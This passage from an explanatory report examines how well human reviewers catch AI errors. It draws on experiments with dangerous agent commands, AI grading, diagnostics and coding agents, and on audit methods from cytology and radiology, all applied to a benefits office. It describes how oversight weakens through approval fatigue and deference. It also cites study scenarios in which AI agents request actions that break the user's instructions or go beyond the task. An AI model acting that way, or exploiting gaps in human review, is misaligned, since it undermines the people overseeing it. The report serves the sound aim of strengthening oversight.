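The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Together, the testers and the classifier would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

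Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, but people who get through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose those points at random.

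A bigger gap is that Anthropic doesn't report the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the testers blocked harmless commands. Claude Code users reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers blocked harmless commands at the same rate, a 13.6% catch rate would mean that they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but poorly (a d′ of about 0.8). The 5% catch rate after 50 prompts would be hardly better than blocking commands at random. Interpreting the classifier's 89% also requires its false-alarm rate.

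The testers were also working outside their own projects, and someone who could lose a month of work may read a deletion command more carefully than someone paid to work in a test environment. It is also unclear how much they knew, because Anthropic described them as professional testers in the announcement but as developers in a chart caption. The company also chose the commands and published the result to justify a product change. These limitations make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often working developers catch a dangerous command, though they don't make it likely that people would have done better than the classifier.

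### Harsh grades and lenient ones

The testers in that experiment didn't review commands from a human colleague, so it can't show whether they deferred to the AI or would have approved the same commands from a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) included that comparison in a trial with teachers, reported in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work each, with a grade of 5 out of 10. At random, they told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had.

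The grade the teachers reviewed was always a 5, and it was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2. A list beside the work marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade. The researchers measured how far the grade each teacher entered was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

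In the harsh version, teachers' final grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had set the 5, and about 1.6 points away when they thought an AI had. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%, so the headline figure depends partly on the adjustments.

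In the lenient version, the label made no reliable difference, but the estimate is imprecise and the data are also consistent with an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. When the researchers analysed both versions together, they did find a significant difference between them.

Teachers corrected harsh grades more fully than lenient ones, regardless of who had supposedly set the 5. In the lenient version, their final grades were 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair one, which is further off than in the harsh version. The AI label did make them worse at correcting harsh grades. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers defer to the AI should therefore plant both wrongful refusals and wrongful grants.

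Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker, because the teachers rated the grader only after entering their own grade. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the grader they thought more competent.

The trial was an online survey that took about seven minutes, and no real student was waiting for a grade. It doesn't give a catch rate, since an average of 1.4 points could mean that every teacher moved the grade about halfway or that about half of them corrected it completely. The marked answers strengthen the design because they largely rule out the possibility that teachers looked and failed to see the error. Reluctance to overrule the grader, or simple inattention, is a likelier cause.

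A smaller study varied the size of the error. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores in view. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors passed their checks. The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

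The raters scored every video before seeing the AI's score. They seldom changed their own scores afterward, even when they had spotted an error. Leaving a score unchanged therefore kept the planted error out of it.

### A diagnostic AI that gets worse

Reviewers may also have to notice when a reliable AI stops being reliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 people they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last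 ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to answer first and could revise after seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there equals the catch rate. The catch rate was 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for people who judged first, compared with 50% for random guessing. With only 24 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that judging first helped.

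The judge-first group gave their first answers without the AI, and the accuracy of those answers did not reliably fall from block to block. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so some of them judged the recording correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Schlicker and colleagues note that people's confidence in their own diagnoses dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, and suggest that they wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI.

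Only 6 of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

Participants also lowered accuracy when the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI got nine of ten recordings right, but participants averaged 81%. They must therefore have overturned between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one wrong answer.

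The blocks always came in the same order, so the effects of a failing AI are hard to separate from those of a long session. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They meant this as an extra clue that something was broken, but it may have confused people instead. It is also unusual for an AI to be wrong every time. A real AI would more likely fail for only some patients, which could be harder to notice.

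### Code that passes its tests

The programming experiment *Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to showing where a review goes wrong. Its 36 participants each supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks. The agent produced correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed an automatic check in two, and code with a defect that the check missed in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

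Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate varied widely by defect. They fixed 75% of the cases in which a billing function ignored refunds, but only 8% of those in which a timetable function merged two classes because one began when the other ended.

The researchers then traced what happened in each of the 71 cases:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
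| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop, between the first two rows, comes from people who checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. For the billing defect, the useful test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. An activity log would have shown extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, including most of the misses.

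These were small exercises, and one participant said they felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The study doesn't report how often people "fixed" code that was already right. Kaufman and Murali (2026) report both kinds of mistake in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines stating what should be true when a program runs. The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall.

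### What the reviewer can see

Reviewers miss some errors mainly because the screen leaves out information they need. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the user allowed only summary totals and that the agent built the file from raw invoices.

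Volunteers who saw a short description of each action caught 45% of the unsafe requests and wrongly blocked 8% of the legitimate ones. Another group, who saw the user's original instruction and a summary linking the request to the agent's earlier steps, caught 76% and wrongly blocked 14%. Their d′ was 1.8, against 1.3 for the first group, so they were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones as well as more willing to block requests. They also took twice as long, about 33 seconds per decision. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log did nearly as well as those who saw the summary, and the difference could be due to chance.

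In other cases the reviewer and the researcher may disagree about what counts as an error. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people without software backgrounds to approve or deny all 18 actions of a simulated assistant. They approved the actions that the task required 94% of the time and blocked the seven that went beyond it 60% of the time. Only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88% allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. If an office scores its reviewers against answers that reasonable people dispute, some of the misses will be disagreements of this kind.

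The studies that report a catch rate compare as follows:

| Experiment | Planted error | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous command | 14% | Not reported | |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Silent defect in code | 39% | Not reported | |
| Dong and colleagues | Wrong score for a video | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | Request that breaks instructions | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
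| Kaufman and Murali | Incorrect assertion | 49% | 26% | 0.6 |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Wrong diagnosis | 52% or 65% | No correct answers to overturn | |
| Yan | Action beyond the task | 60% | 6% | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | Request that breaks instructions | 76% | 14% | 1.8 |

The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages, but none is close to the careful benefits reviewer's 3.2, so that figure seems rather optimistic.

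### Session length, expertise and confidence

Anthropic's testers did worse late in a session, but the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved. They caught 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions turned out. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Feedback works against the effect of fatigue, but an office doesn't get this benefit if its reviewers never learn what they missed.

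One visible failure may not keep people alert for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this result is tentative.

Knowing the subject helped in some of these studies. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, moderately experienced radiologists rated 25% of the images correctly when the AI was wrong, barely more than inexperienced ones. Only the very experienced did much better. In the heart-sound study, experience didn't change the results.

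In the teacher trial, the AI label had a clear effect on younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers and little effect on the others, but the estimates overlap enough that Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* goes further, reporting that these teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. However, the trial's comparison is between an AI's grade and a colleague's within each group, so a group could show a large effect of the label and still correct AI grades better than the other groups.

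In almost every experiment, participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. When participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Average confidence was 4.1 for the timetable defect that almost nobody caught and 4.5 for the billing defect that most people caught. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were about as confident about the incorrect assertions as about the correct ones. In the heart-sound study, people became less confident in their unaided answers even though those answers stayed about as accurate.

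People's ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more informative. Sixteen participants in the programming study caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. Such ratings might help a manager compare the same reviewer's work on different days, but they didn't help to compare one person with another, because people use the scale differently.

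### Applying laboratory catch rates to an office

The benefits office can't use any of these catch rates as an estimate of its own. The same 36 people caught one defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time, so a researcher could have gotten a very different average by choosing different defects. The office's rate will likewise depend on which mistakes its AI makes and how visible they are in the file.

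It is also hard to tell whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low for the benefits office. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and 7 of Yan's 18 actions went too far, whereas the office has 2 errors in 100 cases. Because of the prevalence effect, its reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors. But they also know their rules, answer for their decisions, and handle cases that matter to real applicants, and any of these could make them more careful than a volunteer in a 20-minute session.

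Differences between conditions within an experiment are more useful to an office than the overall rates, because the people and errors in each condition are similar. It is worth testing on the office's own screens whether a fuller display raises both catches and false alarms, as it did in the experiment. It is also worth testing whether judging first helps the office's reviewers, since it didn't protect the physicians from the planted errors and an office might otherwise adopt that rule and assume it works.

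The experiments also suggest that the office's assumed catch rate may be too high. If it assumes 80%, it expects each reviewer to let through 4 of the 20 wrong decisions a month. At the 40% to 60% common in these studies, each would let through 8 to 12. Across ten reviewers, that is 80 to 120 wrong decisions a month instead of 40, a reasonable range to plan for until the office has results from its own queue.

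## Re-checking a random sample of finished decisions

Planted errors test reviewers on mistakes that somebody else chose. To find out how many of the AI's own mistakes get past its reviewers, an organisation has to re-check real decisions after the reviewers have finished with them. Re-checking needs no invented errors, but it is harder to score because the right answers aren't known in advance. The organisation has to rely on the judgment of a second person, who may be no more attentive than the first.

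### From a sample to a catch rate

At the benefits office, software could randomly draw 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions finished each month, including approvals. The software should draw from the complete list, and neither reviewers nor their managers should be able to swap a case out. If the office holds its letters until the re-review is over, it can correct errors before they reach applicants. A later section covers how many cases to draw and whether to favour risky ones.

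A senior reviewer who did not work on the case reads the file, decides it afresh, and writes down the decision and the evidence for it. If this decision differs from the first reviewer's, the senior reviewer grades the difference by its consequences.

An audit's error rate depends heavily on how reviewers grade disagreements. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants re-read 993 scans that trainee radiologists had reported overnight. They disagreed with 144 of the reports, or 14.5%, but classed 88 of those disagreements as minor. Major discrepancies affected only 1.8% of the scans. The benefits office should therefore define major and minor errors in advance, so that nobody can later choose the definition that gives the most convenient error rate. For example, it could class a wrongful refusal as major and a misspelled street name as minor.

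The first reviewer should have a chance to respond, because they may know something the file doesn't show, such as what an applicant said by phone. If the two still disagree, a third assessor decides, ideally without knowing who gave which answer.

If all ten reviewers work like the careful reviewer, and the senior reviewers make no mistakes, the office can expect roughly these results:

| | Found in the 10% sample | Estimate for the month |
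|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 4 of 974 | 40 |
| Right overturns | 16 of 26 | 160 |
| Wrong overturns | 10 of 26 | 100 |

The catch rate follows from the first two rows:

catch rate = right overturns ÷ (right overturns + wrong approvals) = 160 ÷ 200 = 80%

Medical laboratories use the same calculation for cervical smears, samples of cells that staff examine for early signs of cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives an example in *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997). A laboratory finds 20 abnormal smears among 1,000, then re-checks the other 980 and finds five more. Its first check therefore missed 5 of the 25 abnormal smears, or 20%.

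The office should report wrong approvals and wrong overturns separately. Its careful reviewers leave 140 wrong decisions in 10,000, an error rate of 1.4%. If all ten approved everything unread, the rate would be 2%. The difference looks small because the careful reviewers' wrong overturns offset many of the errors they correct. Among approvals alone, the error rate is 0.4% for careful reviewers and 2% for rubber-stampers, a difference that is much easier to detect.

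### Why appeals and overturns are the wrong cases to check

Many organisations re-examine a decision only if a reviewer overturned the AI or somebody complained. Overturned cases can reveal false alarms, but they include no cases where a reviewer wrongly approved the AI's decision.

The careful reviewer, for example, has the same overturn rate as the less attentive one who works with a worse AI. Each makes about 16 correct overturns and 10 wrong ones a month. A senior reviewer who checked every overturn would therefore rate them equally, although the less attentive one lets through more than three times as many errors.

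Appeals include some wrong approvals, but not a representative sample. Someone who receives a benefit by mistake has no reason to appeal, and Cigna's low estimate of PxDx appeals suggests that many people who are wrongly refused one never appeal.

Medical laboratories have measured how much this kind of selection can matter. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* compares published studies in which laboratories re-examined smears first read as negative. At one state laboratory, re-examination found abnormal cells in 0.7% of a random sample and in 13.6% of smears from women later diagnosed with a serious lesion or cancer. Both figures may be correct, but only the one from the random sample reflects the laboratory's ordinary work.

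*Smear misclassification in a cervical cancer screening programme* (Lynge, Arffmann and colleagues, 1993) found a similar gap within a single Danish county. Two pathologists reviewed 633 negative smears from 60 women who later developed invasive cervical cancer and from matched women who did not. The odds of having at least one smear that should have been positive were about 22 times higher for the women with cancer. Some of that difference is expected, because a missed abnormality can leave a cancer untreated. Because of the difference, reviewing only the cancer cases would not give the programme's overall error rate.

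Laboratories still rely on selected cases for some of their checks. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports a survey in which 62.5% of the laboratories that answered the question monitored their pathologists by reviewing cases where the smear and a tissue sample seriously disagreed. Such cases are good for finding out what went wrong, but a woman whose smear was wrongly read as normal may have no tissue sample to compare it with, at least until she develops symptoms.

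### Accuracy scores in content moderation

Social media companies built re-review into their moderators' daily work. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* describes Facebook's process around 2020. An AI system or a user flagged a post, and a moderator decided whether it broke the rules. About 15,000 people did this work for Facebook and Instagram, most employed by outside contractors.

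Vice reported that Facebook's moderators reviewed more than 10 million posts a week and that the company aimed for an error rate below 1%. An error rate of 1% on 10 million posts would mean 100,000 wrong decisions a week.

In *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019), Casey Newton described the effect on staff at one contractor, Cognizant. Quality-assurance auditors re-checked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and Facebook employees re-checked some of the auditors' decisions. Moderators whose accuracy score fell below 95% risked losing their jobs. They could appeal when an auditor marked them wrong, and some confronted the auditors in person. One moderator objected that the score measured only agreement, so if he and the auditor both left up an obvious advertisement for cocaine, the decision would count as correct.

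Suppose an auditor checks 50 of a moderator's decisions a week. Two errors give a score of 96% and three give 94%, so a single disputed post can decide whether the moderator meets the target. A moderator who is right exactly 95% of the time would miss it in about 46% of weeks by chance alone. This helps explain the pressure, and moderators in that position would very likely argue over every point.

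A 95% accuracy target would also be useless at the benefits office. Its AI is right 98% of the time, so a reviewer who approves everything would score 98% and pass, while the careful reviewer would score 98.6%. When errors are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of whether reviewers catch them.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many complaints they received about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reversed as a result. Those counts come only from decisions that somebody contested, so they have the same bias as appeals against refused benefits. The Act also requires indicators of accuracy and error for automated moderation, but these don't measure whether the people checking the automated tool notice its mistakes.

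### Second readers who miss the same errors

Cervical screening has the longest experience with compulsory re-review. US rules require a laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that its cytotechnologists, the staff who read them, have called negative. A supervisor or another qualified person does the second reading. The laboratory must choose the cases at random and include some from patients at higher risk.

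CDC's 1997 guidance treats random re-examination as the only way to calculate a laboratory's miss rate. It recommends further investigation if that rate exceeds 20%, and puts the lowest achievable rate for reading smears manually at about 5%. But the second reader is also searching for rare targets, since typically fewer than 1% of the re-examined smears are abnormal, and knows that a colleague has already called them all normal.

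Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001) measured how well such second readings work in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, using data from a clinical trial with 25,124 smears. Routine re-examination missed 73% of the abnormal smears put through it, more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. It found 11 abnormal cases, while an automated system called AutoPap found 80 and missed 34%. They concluded that laboratories cannot use routine re-examination to calculate the miss rate of the first reading.

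CDC and Renshaw disagree less than they seem to. Random selection is necessary for a fair estimate, but it isn't enough if the second reader overlooks most of the errors. In CDC's example, the second reader found five missed smears. If those were only 27% of the missed smears, the true total would have been 18 or 19, and the laboratory's miss rate would have been about 48% instead of 20%.

When the second reader overlooks the first reader's misses, the first reader's catch rate always looks higher than it is. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most laboratories using re-examination claimed to catch well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies found a rate of around 80%. Weak second readings could account for most of that gap. If the first reader catches 80 of 100 abnormal smears and the second reader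 finds 6 of the remaining 20 (30%), the laboratory will calculate a catch rate of 80 ÷ 86, or 93%.

A poor second reading also makes it hard to identify a poor first reader. Suppose two cytotechnologists, A and B, each read 10,000 smears a year, of which 250 are abnormal. A misses 20% of the abnormal smears and B misses 40%. A 10% sample of the smears each called negative will include about 5 missed abnormalities for A and 10 for B.

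If the second reading found every miss, investigating anyone with eight or more misses in the year's sample would identify the weaker reader 79% of the time and wrongly cast suspicion on the better one 12% of the time. If the second reading finds only 27% of the misses, the expected counts fall to 1.4 for the better reader and 2.7 for the weaker one. Investigating anyone with three or more would then identify the weaker reader about half the time and wrongly cast suspicion on the better one 15% of the time.

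Some laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom do the quick reading before the full examination instead of after it. At the Canadian laboratory in the 2009 study, one reader spent 45 to 90 seconds on each smear and noted whether it looked abnormal. The second reader, who did the full examination, didn't know what the first had written. If either reader flagged the smear, it went to a pathologist for the final diagnosis.

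Because the quick look comes first, the quick reader cannot rely on an earlier verdict. The laboratory can also measure the quick reader's catch rate, which is the share of abnormal smears found in the full examination that the quick look had also flagged. It uses that rate to correct its estimate of what the full examination missed. From 51,792 smears, Renshaw and colleagues estimated that the laboratory caught 85% of abnormal cases in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Rates for individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64% to 100%, though some had read only a few hundred smears, too few to contain many abnormal ones.

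The same data allowed a test of whether flagging rates, the laboratory equivalent of overturn rates, can substitute for catch rates. In the first eight months, cytotechnologists who called more smears abnormal also caught a larger share of the truly abnormal ones, with a correlation of 0.83. In the second period the correlation was only 0.28, and there was none among a group of 11 selected to have an average catch rate of 95%. The exact values are uncertain with so few people, but flagging rates seem useful mainly when some members of the group are doing badly.

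The benefits office can measure its senior reviewers' catch rate by adding seeded errors to their pile, presented as ordinary finished decisions. Mixing in some real decisions that the first reviewer overturned would also stop the senior reviewers from assuming that every case in front of them is an approval. The office can then correct its estimate:

wrong approvals in the month = wrong approvals found ÷ (share of approvals sampled × senior reviewers' catch rate)

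If the senior reviewers find 2 wrong approvals in a 10% sample and catch half of the seeded errors, the estimated total is 2 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) = 40 wrong approvals. Without the correction, the office would estimate 20 and put its reviewers' catch rate at 89%. As before, the correction will be too small if the seeded errors are easier to spot than the AI's real mistakes.

Senior reviewers should also record their own decision, and the evidence for it, before they see the first reviewer's. Otherwise they can simply click "agree", which takes less effort than reaching a decision independently. The next section considers whether to hide the AI's answer from them as well.

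### Colleagues who go easy on one another

The American College of Radiology runs a well-known re-review program called RADPEER. Radiologists often compare a new scan with the patient's previous one, and in RADPEER they score the earlier report at the same time. A score of 1 means agreement. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 mean that the earlier radiologist missed or misread something, with higher scores for errors that should have been easier to avoid. A score of 0, added later, is for praise.

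O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, tested peer review of cases that software chose at random. Ten radiologists in a Canadian practice reviewed 1,705 earlier reports and agreed with 99.1% of them. They gave ten reports (0.6%) a score of 3 or 4, which counts as a clinically significant discrepancy. Other studies using RADPEER scores found rates between 0.2% and 3.0%.

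These rates look low beside other evidence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts the everyday rate of errors and discrepancies at 3% to 5% of reports. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite blinded studies in which radiologists disagreed on 30% or more of cases. They also offer an innocent explanation for part of the gap: blinded studies tend to use more abnormal scans, and most disagreements are about abnormalities that one reader missed.

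Reviewers also seem to score leniently. In one study that O'Keeffe and colleagues describe, researchers read the comments attached to scores of 1 and found criticisms that should have earned a 2. In another, radiologists at the same institution varied in how often they gave a 2, from 0% to 7.3% of the time. The Canadian reviewers, who were scoring their own business partners, gave a 2 to only 0.1% of reports, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% in earlier studies.

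Reviewers may find it easier to criticize their juniors than their peers, because correcting trainees is part of a consultant's job and correcting a partner can be awkward. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants disagreed with 14% of trainees' provisional reports on 1,250 CT scans, almost the same rate as in the study of overnight reports. The comparison with the Canadian study doesn't prove that colleagues are lenient, since trainees presumably make more mistakes than their seniors and CT scans are harder to read than many of the images in that study.

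To reduce leniency, the benefits office can remove the first reviewer's name and send cases to senior reviewers on another team. It can also ask senior reviewers only to decide the case and have software compare the two decisions, so that senior reviewers don't have to declare a colleague wrong. A separate panel can then grade the disagreements. The office should also give some cases to two senior reviewers independently, because a senior reviewer who rarely disagrees with first reviewers may be lenient or careless.

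Some reviewers don't complete all their assigned reviews. The Canadian radiologists left 24% of theirs undone, and one completed only 26%. Some of the gaps had technical causes, such as missing images, but the practice didn't record the reasons. Skipped reviews can bias a random sample, because people under time pressure are likely to skip the hardest cases. If 3% of the skipped reports contained significant errors, the true rate would have been about 1.2%, twice the reported figure.

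An office should therefore publish the completion rate alongside the error rate and reassign skipped cases instead of replacing them with new ones. Reminders also help. O'Keeffe and colleagues mention a programme in which monthly reports to each radiologist raised completion from 42% to 76% over a year.

### Knowing how the case turned out

A RADPEER reviewer can see the patient's newer scan. If the newer scan shows a large tumour, a faint shadow on the older one will look far more obvious than it did to the first radiologist. The same can happen in a benefits office when a senior reviewer learns that an applicant was later convicted of fraud. An odd bank transfer that seemed unimportant at the time may then look like a warning that the first reviewer ignored.

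Hindsight makes first reviewers look worse, while leniency and inattention among auditors make them look better. These biases won't cancel out, because they affect different cases. Hindsight matters most after a complaint or a scandal, when the outcome is known and people are looking for someone to blame.

An audit of Poland's cervical screening programme re-examined smears that laboratories had read as normal in women who turned out to have invasive cancer. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes how the researchers mixed these suspected misses with randomly selected smears and gave the whole set to three expert pathologists. The final analysis included 374 suspected misses and 866 randomly selected smears. Mixing them was a good remedy because an expert who saw an ambiguous cell could not assume that the woman had developed cancer.

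The audit was also incomplete because laboratories refused or were unable to provide about 30% of the suspected misses and 22% of the comparison smears. The researchers found few differences between the smears in their analysis and the suspected misses left out of it, which is reassuring. Still, an organisation that plans to audit its reviewers should keep its own copy of each file.

For the benefits office, that copy should show the file as it stood when the reviewer decided, without later letters, payments or appeals. When the office investigates a complaint, it can add about ten similar cases that nobody complained about and ask a senior reviewer to decide all of them. If the senior reviewer also approves the decision that caused the complaint, the first reviewer's mistake was probably easy to make.

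### Errors and differences of judgment

When a second reviewer disagrees with the first, the second may be the one who is wrong. In the Canadian study, a committee reviewed all ten significant discrepancies and decided that each was a real error, but this is less conclusive because the committee knew which reports a colleague had already criticised. In another study that O'Keeffe and colleagues cite, several specialists separately scored how serious 25 such discrepancies were. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

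The definition of an error can affect the measured error rate as much as the quality of the work does. CDC's appendix includes a study of 435 smears from high-risk patients, all first read as negative. The miss rate was 9.4% when only definite lesions counted as errors, and 25% when cells of uncertain significance were included. CDC advises outside inspectors to count only definite lesions, but allows laboratories to use the broader definition internally, where the aim is to learn from borderline cases.

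CDC says that re-examination should follow the same routine as the first reading, because an exhaustive search doesn't replicate normal practice. A senior reviewer who spends two hours on a file will find errors that nobody could be expected to find in ten minutes. Those errors still harm the applicant and belong in the estimate of how many wrong decisions the office issues, but they aren't evidence of rubber-stamping.

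To separate the two, the office can give a disputed case to five other reviewers, without telling them it is disputed, and allow them the usual time. Suppose the first reviewer approved the refusal of a parent's application, and the only sign of the child in the file was a nursery payment in the bank statements. If four of the five notice the payment and overturn the refusal, the first reviewer should probably have caught it too. If only one does, the case was hard, and the office might do better to make the AI highlight such payments. If all five notice the payment but disagree about whether it proves the child lives with the applicant, the office needs a clearer rule.

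## Comparing reviewers with people who have not seen the AI's answer

Re-checking finished decisions shows how many errors reviewers miss, but not whether the AI's proposal influenced their judgment. A reviewer who wrongly approves a refusal may have copied the AI, or may have read the whole file and made the same mistake independently. To tell these apart, an organisation has to find out what people decide without seeing the AI's answer.

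In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed it, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. But as with the Spanish police and VioGén, agreement alone can't show whether the officers were biased, because nobody knows what they would have decided without the score.

### Measuring deference

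In the benefits office, software would draw a random sample of cases and send each one to a second person as well as to the usual reviewer. The second person reads the file and decides, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. The office then compares how often each group reached the AI's conclusion:

deference = agreement with the AI when people see its answer − agreement when they don't

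If the usual reviewers agree with the AI in 97% of the sampled cases and the blind readers in 85%, deference is 12 percentage points. Blind readers disagree with the AI in 15 cases out of 100, and seeing its answer removes 12 of those 15 disagreements, or 80%.

The 80% is also worth reporting, because the gap can't exceed the rate at which blind readers disagree with the AI. If the cases are easy and blind readers agree with the AI 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread will show deference of only 2 percentage points.

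The blind readers should be ordinary reviewers taking turns. If the office uses its most senior staff, the gap between their decisions and the other reviewers' will reflect a difference in skill as well as the effect of the AI's answer. The office should also remove any AI-written summary, highlighting or half-drafted refusal letter from the file, because these would reveal the AI's answer.

A version that takes less staff time has one person record an answer before seeing the AI's, as the judge-first group in the heart-sound study did. This records every time the reviewer changes their answer after seeing the AI's. But people who have just committed to an answer may respond to the AI differently from people who see its proposal first, so the result may not apply to the office's normal reviews.

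### When following the AI is the right thing to do

A gap of 12 points could mean that reviewers are copying the AI's mistakes or that the AI is correcting theirs. The table shows two hypothetical offices with the same agreement rates, each based on 1,000 cases.

| | Accurate AI (20 wrong answers) | Poor AI (140 wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI: blind, then shown | 85%, 97% | 85%, 97% |
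| AI errors caught: blind, then shown | 17 of 20, 16 of 20 | 130 of 140, 25 of 140 |
| Correct AI answers rejected: blind, then shown | 133 of 980, 14 of 980 | 20 of 860, 5 of 860 |
| Correct final decisions: blind, then shown | 86.4%, 98.2% | 97%, 88% |

In the first office, people working alone get about one case in seven wrong. Seeing the AI's proposal prevents nearly all of those mistakes but leads to one more missed error. In the second, people working alone do better than the AI, and seeing its answer makes their work much worse. The two agreement rates are not enough to tell these offices apart, so each office needs reference answers.

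When the decision is simply to grant or refuse, the comparison requires correct answers only for cases where the first reviewer and the blind reader disagree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case can't make one more accurate than the other. In the first office, the two might disagree about 142 cases, with the first reviewer right in 130. In the second, they might disagree about 130, with the first reviewer right in 20. Finding the correct answers for 130 or 142 cases is far less work than finding them for all 1,000.

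The office can use that shortcut to find out whether the AI's answer helps or harms overall, but not to calculate a catch rate, because the shortcut leaves out the errors that both people approved.

### How much do honest experts disagree?

Any two competent people will disagree on some cases, so some of the blind readers' disagreements with the AI are to be expected. The office can measure this by giving some of the cases to two blind readers and comparing their answers. If the two readers also agree only 85% of the time, the AI disagrees with them about as often as a colleague would, and its 15% disagreement rate is no sign that it is worse than a person. If the usual reviewers agree with one another 85% of the time when working blind, a 97% match with the AI would also be suspicious.

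Raw agreement can flatter two readers who mostly give the same answer anyway. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

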